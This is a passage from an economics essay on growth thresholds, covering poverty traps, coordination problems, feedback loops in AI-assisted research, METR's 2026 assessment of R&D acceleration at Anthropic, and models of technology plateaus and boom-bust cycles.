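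These results are evidence against a critical density of manufacturing jobs, but they don't test whether a single dam has a minimum useful size. There could also be a threshold among the least industrial counties that doesn't show up in these results. The estimates of attraction use changes after 1960, when most of the building was over, and the lowest of the three density bands covers about 60 per cent of counties. An average over that band could hide a sharp change within it.

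### Poverty traps

If many poor countries were below a threshold, their incomes should have stagnated. Kraay and McKenzie examined 110 countries from 1960 to 2010 and found that income per person grew by an average of 2.2 per cent a year in the poorest fifth, compared with 1.9 per cent across all 110. A few countries did stagnate, including Burundi and Nicaragua. But Nicaragua started seven times as rich as Burundi, so one income threshold could hardly explain both.

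Attempts to fit big push models to data have produced conflicting results. Graham and Temple, cited by Kraay and McKenzie, place about a quarter of 127 countries in the lower of two possible outcomes, a trap in which a typical country has a third to a half of the income it could have. Caucutt and Kumar find that small changes in their model's assumptions remove the trap. Even where it exists, a one-off subsidy of about 5 per cent of income would end it. Kraay and McKenzie reasonably ask why much larger amounts of aid have not already done so.

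Kraay and McKenzie argue that people are less likely to be trapped at a small scale when they can choose from many sizes of business. Someone who can choose only between a tiny business and a large one may never manage the move to the large one. With ten sizes to choose from, the steps are smaller, and with hundreds they nearly disappear. Among 2,200 small businesses in Sri Lanka, for example, start-up costs varied widely, and a tenth of the firms began with $100 or less. Kraay and McKenzie think traps are most likely in remote areas with few alternatives, such as parts of East Africa where herders need a minimum number of cattle to migrate to better pasture. By the same reasoning, a town that can start with a diesel generator and add turbines later does not have to wait until it can support a power station.

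Newer studies offer more support for thresholds. In an experiment in Bangladesh described by Bandiera and colleagues, a charity gave livestock to very poor women in randomly chosen groups of villages. Balboni and colleagues found that households with assets above about $504 after the transfer, adjusted for local prices, tended to keep accumulating assets, while those below that level tended to lose them.

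The closest evidence on infrastructure is Garg's 2025 study of more than 4,000 industrial zones in India, which the same review summarises. A zone's arrival raised industrial employment by 60 per cent within 15 years. Garg attributes a third of the gain to coordination, which moved places from a stable outcome with little industry to one with more. Better fundamentals, such as subsidised land and improved infrastructure, account for the rest. The split depends on a model of outcomes that nobody observed, so the exact fraction deserves some caution. Still, the study is fairly direct evidence that coordination can matter, even when it is not a project's main benefit.

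### What removes the threshold

A standoff ends when the builder can count on enough users. One large customer may be enough. Murphy and colleagues give the example of Colombia's coffee boom in the 1880s, when a single industry needed enough rail transport to cover the fixed cost. Similarly, someone who owned all ten factories in the earlier example would have no reason to wait, because they would spend 60 on the line and gain 70.

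Separate owners can get the same result with long contracts. If nine factories each promise to pay 6.70, the builder is sure of 60.30 and can borrow against it. But the promises have to last as long as the debt, and a new factory may not be able to credibly promise to pay for thirty years.

A state guarantee covers the builder's losses if too few users come. Rosenstein-Rodan argued that governments with enough control over the whole plan could give one at no cost to themselves, since the plan as a whole was much less risky than its parts. If the guarantee persuades all ten factories to build, the state pays nothing. But if only five do, they can pay at most 35 and the state owes at least 25.

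A few very large companies buy the power for AI data centres, which makes this case more like Colombian coffee than the ten factories. A company the size of Amazon can contract for a power station's whole output. It also orders the chips and the building, so it doesn't have to guess whether somebody else will. Because it can sell computing to distant customers, it doesn't need its neighbours to industrialise first. The conditions for a standoff are therefore mostly absent at a single site, and a shortage of power there is more likely to be due to construction lead times. Such a shortage ends when construction is finished, whereas a standoff can last indefinitely even though everyone would gain from ending it.

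Coordination is probably harder further up the supply chain. A transformer manufacturer needs many years of orders to justify a new factory, so it may refuse to expand during a boom if it doubts the boom will last. Developers who would share a new transmission line face something close to the ten-factory problem if any of them can withdraw. The largest AI companies could help in both cases by paying for capacity in advance. But a supplier that builds for one giant customer may have nobody else to sell to if that customer's plans change.

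## When improvement begins to feed itself

A railway with nine customers covers its cost, but it does not help produce more railways. Some technologies, however, help produce their own successors. Engineers use today's computers to design the next chips, and AI laboratories use their models to write code for newer models. If that help is strong enough to pass the feedback threshold, growth speeds up by itself.

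The usual starting point is an equation for research that Charles Jones published in 1995 and that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

new ideas per year = L^λ · A^φ

L is the amount of research labour and A is the stock of existing ideas. In AI research, A stands for algorithmic efficiency, or how little training compute (the arithmetic used to train a model) it takes to reach a given level of capability. The exponents are elasticities, so if A rises by 1 per cent and L stays fixed, the flow of new ideas changes by φ per cent. Existing ideas can help researchers find new ones, which raises φ, but researchers also tend to find the easy ideas first, which lowers it.

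Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ · A^(φ−1). With research labour fixed, growth slows as ideas accumulate if φ is below 1, stays constant if φ is exactly 1, and speeds up if φ is above 1. The table shows a stock of ideas that initially grows by 10 per cent a year.

| φ | Years to double | Years to double again | Years for the third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 11.7 | 16.6 |
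| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 |

In the bottom row, the doublings get so short that the stock becomes infinite in year 20. Like the infinite incomes in Jones and Tonetti, this result should not be taken literally. An elasticity above 1 today may also fall later.

Growth changes only gradually as φ rises past 1. If φ is 1.01, each doubling takes 0.7 per cent less time than the one before, and the doubling time halves only after a hundred doublings, so someone watching a technology cross this threshold would probably not notice.

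In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, φ has been well below 1, and these industries kept growing because they kept adding researchers. With λ at 1 and φ at 0.5, for example, research labour that grows by 1 per cent a year sustains 2 per cent annual growth in ideas. Cunningham and colleagues call the ratio of the two growth rates, λ/(1 − φ), the return to research.

### AI joins the researchers

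Only people do research in the original equation. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, so the condition for growth to speed up by itself becomes

φ + (elasticity of new ideas to AI capability × elasticity of AI capability to algorithms) > 1

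Suppose φ is 0.5 and a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms makes AI 1 per cent more capable. If that extra capability raises the flow of new ideas by 0.3 per cent, adding 0.3 to φ gives 0.8 and growth still fades. If it raises the flow by 0.6 per cent, the total is 1.1 and growth speeds up.

The loop has to offset the rising difficulty of finding ideas, which is 1 − φ, or 0.5 in this example. The fraction it offsets, s, is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 in the weaker case and 1.2 in the stronger case. The feedback threshold is s = 1.

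AI can help research cross the threshold without replacing human researchers, but even complete automation can fall short if good ideas run out quickly.

A loop below the threshold can still raise growth a lot. If algorithms and training compute contribute to capability in the same way, and outside inputs such as staff and chips keep growing at their old rates, the equations imply that growth in capability eventually settles at 1/(1 − s) times its old rate. At s = 0.5 it doubles, and at s = 0.8 it is five times as fast. But if growth in the outside inputs halved, growth in capability would eventually halve too. Above the threshold, growth keeps speeding up instead of settling at a steady rate, even if the outside inputs stop growing.

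### Software, chips and the rest of the economy

Algorithms are only one route by which AI can improve itself. It can also help to design better chips, or make the economy richer so that companies can buy more of them. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, in the model mentioned earlier as a rival to that of Jones and Tonetti, treat the economy as a network in which progress in one field can speed up research in another. Their calibrated condition for growth to accelerate is

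fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA + fY > 1

Each f is the automated share of the work in one activity: software research (fS), chip research (fH), general research (fA) and the production of goods and services (fY). The number in front of each f measures the returns to that activity.

Suppose the world's effective computing power rises by 1 per cent. If AI does a fifth of chip research, total effort in chip research rises by 0.2 per cent. The return to chip research is 5, meaning that each 1 per cent increase in effort makes chips 5 per cent better. The extra 0.2 per cent therefore eventually makes chips 1 per cent better, which raises computing power by another 1 per cent and is enough on its own to keep the loop going. The return is so high because chips have historically improved much faster than research effort has grown.

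Software research has a return of 1, so automating a fifth of it returns only 0.2 per cent. General research raises productivity across the economy, which leaves more money for chips, but its return is only 0.53. Production has a coefficient of 1 because an economy that produces 1 per cent more can pay for 1 per cent more computing. Cunningham and colleagues make the same assumption in their version of the condition.

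| Software research automated | Chip research automated | General research automated | Production automated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.53 |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1.08 |

Equal automation reaches the threshold at about 13 per cent because the four coefficients add up to 7.53, and 1/7.53 is 0.133. Automated work counts towards this share only if more or better AI computing increases the amount done. The 13 per cent therefore can't be compared directly with the 81 per cent of tasks that, on Jones and Tonetti's estimates, machines already do, since most of those machines don't get better at their work when AI does.

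Two thirds of the total in the top row comes from chips. If the return to chip research were 2.5 instead of 5, the threshold would rise from 13 to 20 per cent. Chip improvement is also the slowest part of the loop, since a better design adds no computing power until the chips are made and installed. The condition determines whether growth accelerates, but each cycle of the loop could take many years because the chips have to be manufactured.

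Software avoids most of that delay, which is why the debate about an intelligence explosion concentrates on it. Yet automating all software research and nothing else would only just reach the threshold for acceleration, assuming a return of 1. Progress would accelerate with a return of 1.1 and fade with 0.9, and nobody knows the return precisely enough to tell which would happen. A little automation elsewhere would also be enough to cross the threshold, and it is hard to imagine AI that does all software research but no chip design.

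### How fast automation must advance

The condition treats each f as a fixed elasticity, which is right when the elasticity of substitution (σ) between tasks is 1. When tasks are complements, with σ below 1, each f falls as AI becomes plentiful at the tasks it can do, just as the elasticity did for X in the earlier table. A loop could then start above the threshold and drop below it even if the list of automated tasks doesn't change.

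The earlier example in which output rose 72-fold gives a sense of how fast automation must advance for growth to explode anyway, as it can in the model of Davidson and colleagues. In general, if AI is practically unlimited at its own tasks and people share out the rest, output is proportional to

(1/share of tasks left to people)^(1/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.3, research effort doubles each time the share of tasks left to people falls by 38 per cent. If people start with half of the tasks, they have 31 per cent left after one doubling, 19 per cent after two and 12 per cent after three. Growth accelerates only if each doubling takes less time than the last. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business automates 1.7 per cent of its remaining tasks a year. At that pace, research effort would grow by only about 2.4 per cent a year.

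Whether AI research could move so much faster is an open question. Its tasks are mostly digital, so a new model can take over many of them on the day it is released. But if people must always do some essential part, such as deciding which questions are worth pursuing, their share of the work stops falling and the acceleration ends.

### Fifteen per cent and nine per cent

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to the threshold. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and conclude that growth would become self-sustaining if one more point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

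The figure comes from two estimates. Models trained with twice as much compute score about 4.5 points higher, and the paper assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year, which gives a return to research of 1. To maintain the pace, research effort must therefore double each time efficiency doubles. For AI alone to provide that increase, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point.

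To estimate the actual gain, the paper starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic staff surveyed for the system card of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, reported that AI made them four times as productive. A gain of 9 per cent per point, compounded over 16 points, gives that fourfold increase. In the terms used above, s is about 0.56.

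Both numbers are uncertain. The 15 per cent relies on a study that put algorithmic progress at threefold a year, but the paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold. Tenfold progress would double the return to research and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent, which the 9 per cent would already exceed. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher. The assumption about algorithms could also be wrong, since some algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs.

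The 9 per cent figure comes from a fourfold speed-up that Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely an overestimate. If the true speed-up were twofold, the gain would be a little over 4 per cent a point. Engineers' productivity is also only one part of research effort. But recent gains could be larger than the average over all 16 points. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the latest gain would be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold.

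A second method in the paper gives a smaller estimate of the gain. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI models by the value of a capability gain relative to running more copies. Older studies put that relative value at 0.15 to 0.3, so a laboratory would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. No laboratory publishes this share, though the paper suggests it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. The method also assumes that laboratories already divide their budgets in the best way, which is doubtful while the tools change every few months.

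The paper's conclusion that the loop is below the threshold is therefore only a reasonable guess. The paper acknowledges this uncertainty and says the elasticity is probably rising. It also describes a temporary spurt as quite likely, in which AI speeds up only some kinds of algorithmic progress until the other kinds hold back further progress.

### A doubling at Anthropic

Much better data appeared seven weeks after that paper. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (and where Cunningham works), spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records. It saw test results for unreleased models, compute and staffing figures, and internal surveys, and it interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it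 had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The unreleased models matter a good deal because, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace. He also reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one.

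Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) puts the estimate between 1.1 and 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and at 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR also cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index consists of tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast.

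Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. The bias towards easily checked tasks matters less for the narrow capabilities, because much of the work on algorithms is itself easy to check. A programmer can measure whether new code runs faster, for example. Progress on such tasks could therefore strengthen the loop even if AI improved slowly at nursing or management, but it would be much weaker evidence of an economic takeoff.

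Outsiders cannot check the most important parts of METR's case. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but thinks it is hard to tell by how much. METR and Anthropic researchers were themselves unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence.

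### How much of it was AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, although other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. People still direct the research and use AI mostly as an assistant.

Doubling overall progress would require a much larger gain in researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates this gain from METR's figure. Training compute's contribution to capability growth has not sped up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the gain in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out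 sooner now, so the gain has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates that the total gain is roughly tenfold.

Anthropic staff gave a similar figure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. But the numbers come from informal Slack polls, and METR regards them as very weak evidence. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and noted how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

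Cotra's calculation also assumes that experimental compute stays on its old growth path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to expand it in proportion to the help from AI, since faster researchers have more ideas to test. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 per cent of the proportional gain. Multiplying METR's 80 per cent by 0.55 gives AI a share of 44 per cent, and Tadepalli himself concludes that the share is below half.

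The objection matters because the feedback threshold concerns what happens when outside inputs stay fixed. An acceleration that depends on buying more chips is not self-sustaining in that sense, even if AI gave the company its reason to buy them. Still, Anthropic's incentive to expand its compute does not establish how much it did expand. METR had access to the company's compute figures, which are not public.

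### What a doubling implies

The pace can double without the loop crossing the threshold. In the formula given earlier, growth settles at 1/(1 − s) times its old rate, so a doubling needs only s = 0.5. METR's lower figure of 1.3 corresponds to s = 0.23 and its upper figure of 3 to s = 0.67. Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate of 9 per cent a point implies s = 0.56, which would eventually make growth 2.3 times as fast. This is within METR's range, and both estimates are compatible with a loop that amplifies outside inputs but cannot replace them.

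However, the formula applies only after growth has settled, and Anthropic's has had about a year to settle. If s were above 1, the pace would also double before rising further. The next few measurements should be more informative than this one. A pace that stays near twice the old rate would suggest a loop below the threshold, while a pace that keeps rising as staff and chips grow at their usual rates would suggest a loop above it.

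Cotra considers continued compounding a reasonable default and points out that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR, which is more cautious, found no significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experimental compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it sees a significant risk of faster acceleration. But METR changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view.

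Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own progress in October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The amount of code that AI writes is therefore not a reliable measure of research progress. In an interview reported by The News International at the end of November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in its recent gains. He gave no comparable figures, so his remark is weaker evidence than the October data. It may reflect a real change in the weeks between, or a looser use of the term, since AI can contribute to gains without speeding up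 progress.

Anthropic's safety policy also sets a formal threshold. As Cotra explains, extra requirements apply when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. Anthropic first warned in its stock-market filing that it might meet this threshold imminently. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that models from as early as July had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Even an observed doubling would need a feedback loop only half as strong as self-sustaining acceleration requires.

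## Models that produce bursts and plateaus

A feedback loop makes growth speed up or fade gradually, and complementary inputs alone only slow it. To produce a plateau that ends in a burst, a model needs one mechanism that keeps something scarce for a while and another that ends the scarcity. Several models include both, but their observable predictions differ.

### Waiting for components

A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, is one that many industries can use once they have developed the components that support it. In *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, Helpman and Trajtenberg (1998) model an economy that grows through a series of such technologies. In their model, a new technology is of little use at first because its supporting components do not exist yet, so firms keep using the old one while developers work on those components.

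A simplified example with invented numbers shows the two phases. Suppose 100 workers each produce 1 unit a year with the old technology. When a new technology appears, 20 of them leave production to develop components for it, and together they finish 10 components a year. A worker using the new technology produces 0.05 units a year for each component available, so it takes 20 components to match the old technology. After four years the developers return to production.

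| Year | Components | Output per worker with the new technology | Workers in production | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.5 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 | 20 | 1.0 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 30 | 1.5 | 80 | 120 |
| 4 | 40 | 2.0 | 80 | 160 |
| 5 | 40 | 2.0 | 100 | 200 |

In years 1 and 2, output is a fifth below its starting level because the people developing the new components have stopped producing anything else, and the components add nothing yet. From year 3, firms use the new technology, and output doubles in two years.

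The threshold here is the twentieth component, but output does not jump when developers finish it, because the new technology is then only as good as the old one and a firm gains nothing by switching. Every component after that raises output. Automating a task works the same way in Jones and Tonetti's model.

Assigning more workers to development deepens the dip in output but can also shorten the wait. If 40 workers developed components instead of 20, output would fall to 60, but the new technology would match the old one after one year.

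Developers work on components that nobody can use yet because they expect to sell them later, which takes a lot of foresight. Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, note that in the early models everyone recognises a general-purpose technology on arrival and can predict its value over its whole life. Real inventors often cannot judge a technology's importance for decades. With less foresight, fewer people would leave production, so output would dip less but the technology would take longer to come into use.

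Bekar and colleagues object more fundamentally that economists designed these early models to produce a slowdown followed by a surge. The models also allow only one general-purpose technology at a time, so the whole economy follows that technology's cycle. Helpman and Trajtenberg suggest that the history of electrification may support their pattern, but their model's ability to reproduce the pattern is not further evidence for it. The models don't explain why the cycle repeats either, because a new one begins only when a new technology arrives from outside the model.

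Later models do not necessarily produce a slowdown or a surge. In a 2003 model by van Zon, Fortune and Kronenberg, several general-purpose technologies can exist at once, and one can fail if developers produce too few components for it, so a dip may not be followed by a surge. Carlaw and Lipsey criticize the assumption that only one such technology exists at a time. They built some of the later models themselves, so they are not neutral, but their criticism seems right.

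### Trial and error with linked parts

Progress can also stall when every input is available. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) models a technology as a set of components, each with a cost, that inventors improve by trial and error.

The simplest case is a single component whose cost lies between 0 and 1. Each attempt draws a new cost at random from that range, and the inventor keeps it if it is lower. When the cost is 0.1, one attempt in ten succeeds, and a success halves the cost on average, so the next success takes about twice as many attempts. In any single history, the cost therefore falls in sudden drops separated by longer and longer plateaus, but the average over many histories falls smoothly, as 1/(1 + number of attempts).

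Real components affect one another. Replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt, for example, may also change the cost of loading. In the model, an inventor trying to improve one component draws new random costs for a whole cluster of linked components and accepts them only if the cluster's total cost falls. Large clusters are harder to improve because several draws have to come out low together. Halving the total cost makes the next success four times as rare in a cluster of two and sixteen times as rare in a cluster of four.

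A component can belong to several clusters, and it improves fastest through the smallest of them. The bottleneck is the component whose smallest cluster is larger than anyone else's. If that cluster has d components, the cost of the whole technology eventually falls in proportion to

(number of attempts)^(−1/(γ·d))

where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single component. With γ at 1, doubling the number of attempts cuts the cost by 29 per cent if d is 2 but by only 16 per cent if d is 4.

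The total cost can fall steadily or erratically, depending on how many components tie for slowest to improve. McNerney and colleagues simulated several designs with seven components. In one design, four components tied. Their costs stayed similar, so a lucky draw for one of them lowered the total only a little, and the total fell fairly steadily. In another, one component improved much more slowly than the other six. As those became cheap, the slow component came to account for most of the cost. The total then stayed nearly flat for long stretches, with large, irregular drops when that component improved.

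The drops are large because a successful draw replaces the cost of every component in the cluster. With γ at 1 and a cluster of four, each component's new cost averages a fifth of the cluster's old total. If the bottleneck made up nearly all of that total, its cost falls by about four fifths. The other three components become more expensive, but inventors can soon lower their costs again through their smaller clusters.

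In this model, a plateau lasts because each attempt is unlikely to succeed, and it ends when one succeeds by chance, without a missing input arriving or a quantity passing a critical level. Failed attempts do not make later ones more likely to work. If one attempt in 1,000 works, the expected wait is 1,000 more attempts, whether the plateau has just begun or has already lasted for 5,000. People therefore cannot see the end of the plateau coming, as they can when they are waiting for a power station with a planned opening date. Making ten times as many attempts a year would cut the expected wait in years to a tenth.

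Inventors in the model don't learn from their failures and never change which components depend on which. McNerney and colleagues acknowledge that real engineers learn from failure and also change these dependencies. An engineer who found that one component was slowing improvement in the rest of the product would probably try to redesign the product so that this component affected fewer others.

The evidence for the formula is also weak. Costs typically fall by about 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubles, which fits the model if γ·d is 3. But γ is hard to measure independently, and McNerney and colleagues propose a test against the histories of real designs but do not carry it out. The result about tied bottlenecks is more convincing because it relies mainly on averaging.

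### A spurt that runs into a limit

The burst can also come before the plateau. For example, Cunningham and colleagues think a temporary spurt is likely if AI improves only some kinds of algorithms.

Suppose training a model involves two necessary processes, each of which uses some computing. Efficiency is the inverse of the computing needed. If the two processes have efficiencies A1 and A2, the overall efficiency A satisfies

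1/A = 1/A1 + 1/A2

AI improves only A2, while A1 stays at 1.

| A2 | Computing for both processes | Overall efficiency A | Elasticity of A with respect to A2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 1.125 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| 64 | 1.016 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The first eightfold improvement in A2 raises overall efficiency by 78 per cent, and the next by only 11 per cent. A cannot exceed 1, however high A2 goes, because the first process still uses its unit of computing. Apart from a factor of two, this is the earlier production function with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5.

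The feedback loop weakens too. Let e be the elasticity in the last column. Overall efficiency accelerates by itself only if

φ + k·e − (1 − e) > 1

Here φ is the effect of past improvements in the second process on finding new ones, and k is the strength of the rest of the loop. The term (1 − e) accounts for the fall in e.

With φ at 0.5 and k at 3, the left side starts at 1.5, well above the threshold of 1. It falls to 1 when A2 has risen by two thirds, so the acceleration ends after overall efficiency has risen by only a quarter. When A2 reaches 8, the left side is slightly below zero.

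An estimate of the loop's strength at one moment is therefore weak evidence of how long an acceleration will last. The doubling that METR found at Anthropic could be part of a spurt like this. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run more efficiently, and less in designing new architectures. They recommend recording which kinds of algorithm benefit most from AI, which would help distinguish a spurt from a lasting acceleration.

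Progress resumes when the first process improves. If human researchers double A1 while A2 is 64, A also nearly doubles, from 0.98 to 1.94. If AI instead becomes good at that work too and raises A1 eightfold, A reaches 7.1. If A2 had still been 1, the same eightfold rise in A1 would have taken A only from 0.50 to 0.89, so the earlier gains in A2 are an overhang.

Sometimes there is no such recovery because an algorithm is close to a natural limit. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a kernel, the low-level code that carries out a calculation on a chip. A kernel that is 50 per cent efficient can at most double its efficiency, so further progress must come from elsewhere. Other algorithms have had far more room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on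 one performance measure by a factor of 700.

### Booms and busts on a network

*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) adds investors who build too much, which none of these models includes. An AI winter is a period when funding for AI and interest in it collapse, as happened in the 1980s.

Roman and Bertolotti's model begins with a network of related technologies. Each one grows until it reaches the capacity of its market, and that capacity rises only while neighbouring technologies are further ahead. A stalled technology can start growing again when its neighbours overtake it. Roman and Bertolotti compare this to computer processors, whose clock speeds levelled off before multi-core designs brought renewed growth.

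In the model, technologies that grow quickly but spread their benefits slowly stagnate earlier and at a lower level. This is probably because fast growth closes the gaps between neighbours sooner, and capacity rises only while there are gaps. This follows from how the model defines capacity and may not be true of real technologies.

Roman and Bertolotti then add supply and investment. Sales attract investment, investment creates supply, and supply uses up demand, which later recovers. For a single technology, the outcome depends on the rate at which sales attract investment. With the values chosen for the other parameters, supply dies out if this rate is below 0.001. Between 0.001 and about 0.005 the market settles down, and above that it cycles forever. A slump begins when supply has used up most of the demand, and it ends after investment and supply have fallen far enough for demand to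 recover.

This threshold has nothing to do with minimum scale or with growth that speeds up by itself. It separates steady markets from cyclical ones.

Linking the technologies makes cycles more likely. At an investment rate of 0.001, a network of ten technologies settles down if growth in one raises its neighbours' capacity slowly, but goes through irregular booms and busts if it raises their capacity five times as fast. The booms tend to get larger until demand collapses to zero. Two runs that start almost identically soon diverge, so nobody could predict the dates of the busts far ahead. Networks in which a few technologies have many connections become unstable sooner, because a boom in one of those hubs spreads to many neighbours at once.

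The model's application to AI has little support. Its ten technologies are identical, and Roman and Bertolotti chose the parameters to illustrate its behaviour, not to fit data. Their main comparison is with non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital certificates of ownership that people traded heavily in 2021. A record of 6.1 million NFT transactions rises and falls much like the model's output, but Roman and Bertolotti judged the resemblance by eye. Their data on language models show only growth, which they interpret as the early part of a curve that will later flatten, but steady exponential growth would look much the same so far.

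The model also leaves out construction time. It assumes that supply responds gradually to investment, whereas a power station produces nothing for years and then starts all at once. Roman and Bertolotti call a new AI winter plausible but not inevitable, and they do not predict when one might happen. They also accept that the winter of the 1980s had intellectual as well as economic causes. The model shows that over-investment could produce a slump without any outside shock, but it does not estimate how likely that is for AI.

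### When the steps average out

The fourth premise of the bottleneck account was that steps do not average out across many projects, and simple arithmetic can largely test it.

In the earlier example, 100 equal data centres opened at an even pace over 50 months. If each opened in a random month instead, about seven months would have no openings, but the total would stay close to a straight line. Halfway through, the number open would typically differ from the expected 50 by about 5, or 5 per cent of the final total. This percentage shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of sites, so with 10,000 sites it would be half a per cent. With Clancy's "billion little bottlenecks", the effect of random timing on the total would be practically invisible.

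How uneven the path is depends on the sizes of the sites as well as their number, because many small sites do not smooth out a very large one. If one site had half of the total capacity and the other 99 shared the rest equally, the path would typically be about as uneven as that of four equal sites.

The calculation also assumes that the dates are independent. Suppose instead that builders finish two sites every month, but some cannot run without a shared resource. The table compares four cases. In two of them, the shared resource is a grid connection that opens in month 30. In the last, every site needs equipment from one supplier, which can equip 1.5 sites a month until month 30 and 3 a month afterwards.

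| Month | Nothing shared | 40 sites share a connection | All 100 share a connection | All 100 share a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 15 |
| 20 | 40 | 24 | 0 | 30 |
| 29 | 58 | 35 | 0 | 44 |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 45 |
| 40 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 75 |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

When 40 sites share the connection, the total jumps from 35 to 60 in one month. Growth before the jump is slower than usual but does not stop, because the other 60 sites do not have to wait for it. The total plateaus only when every site depends on the same connection. As in the example with chips and power, the jump only returns the total to its old path.

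A shared supplier delays many sites too, but it serves them one after another. The total grows by 1.5 sites a month, then by 3 for fifteen months while the supplier clears the backlog, and then by 2. Growth speeds up, but the total never jumps. This assumes the supplier doubles its output all at once, and if it expanded gradually, the change of pace would be harder to notice.

In *A Theory of Growth and Volatility at the Aggregate and Firm level*, Comin and Mulani (2005) draw a similar distinction in a model of a whole economy, separating innovations that belong to one firm from general innovations that many firms can freely adopt. In their model, firm-specific innovations cause most of the ups and downs of individual firms. The volatility of the whole economy's productivity growth depends mainly on how often general innovations arrive, since these affect many firms together.

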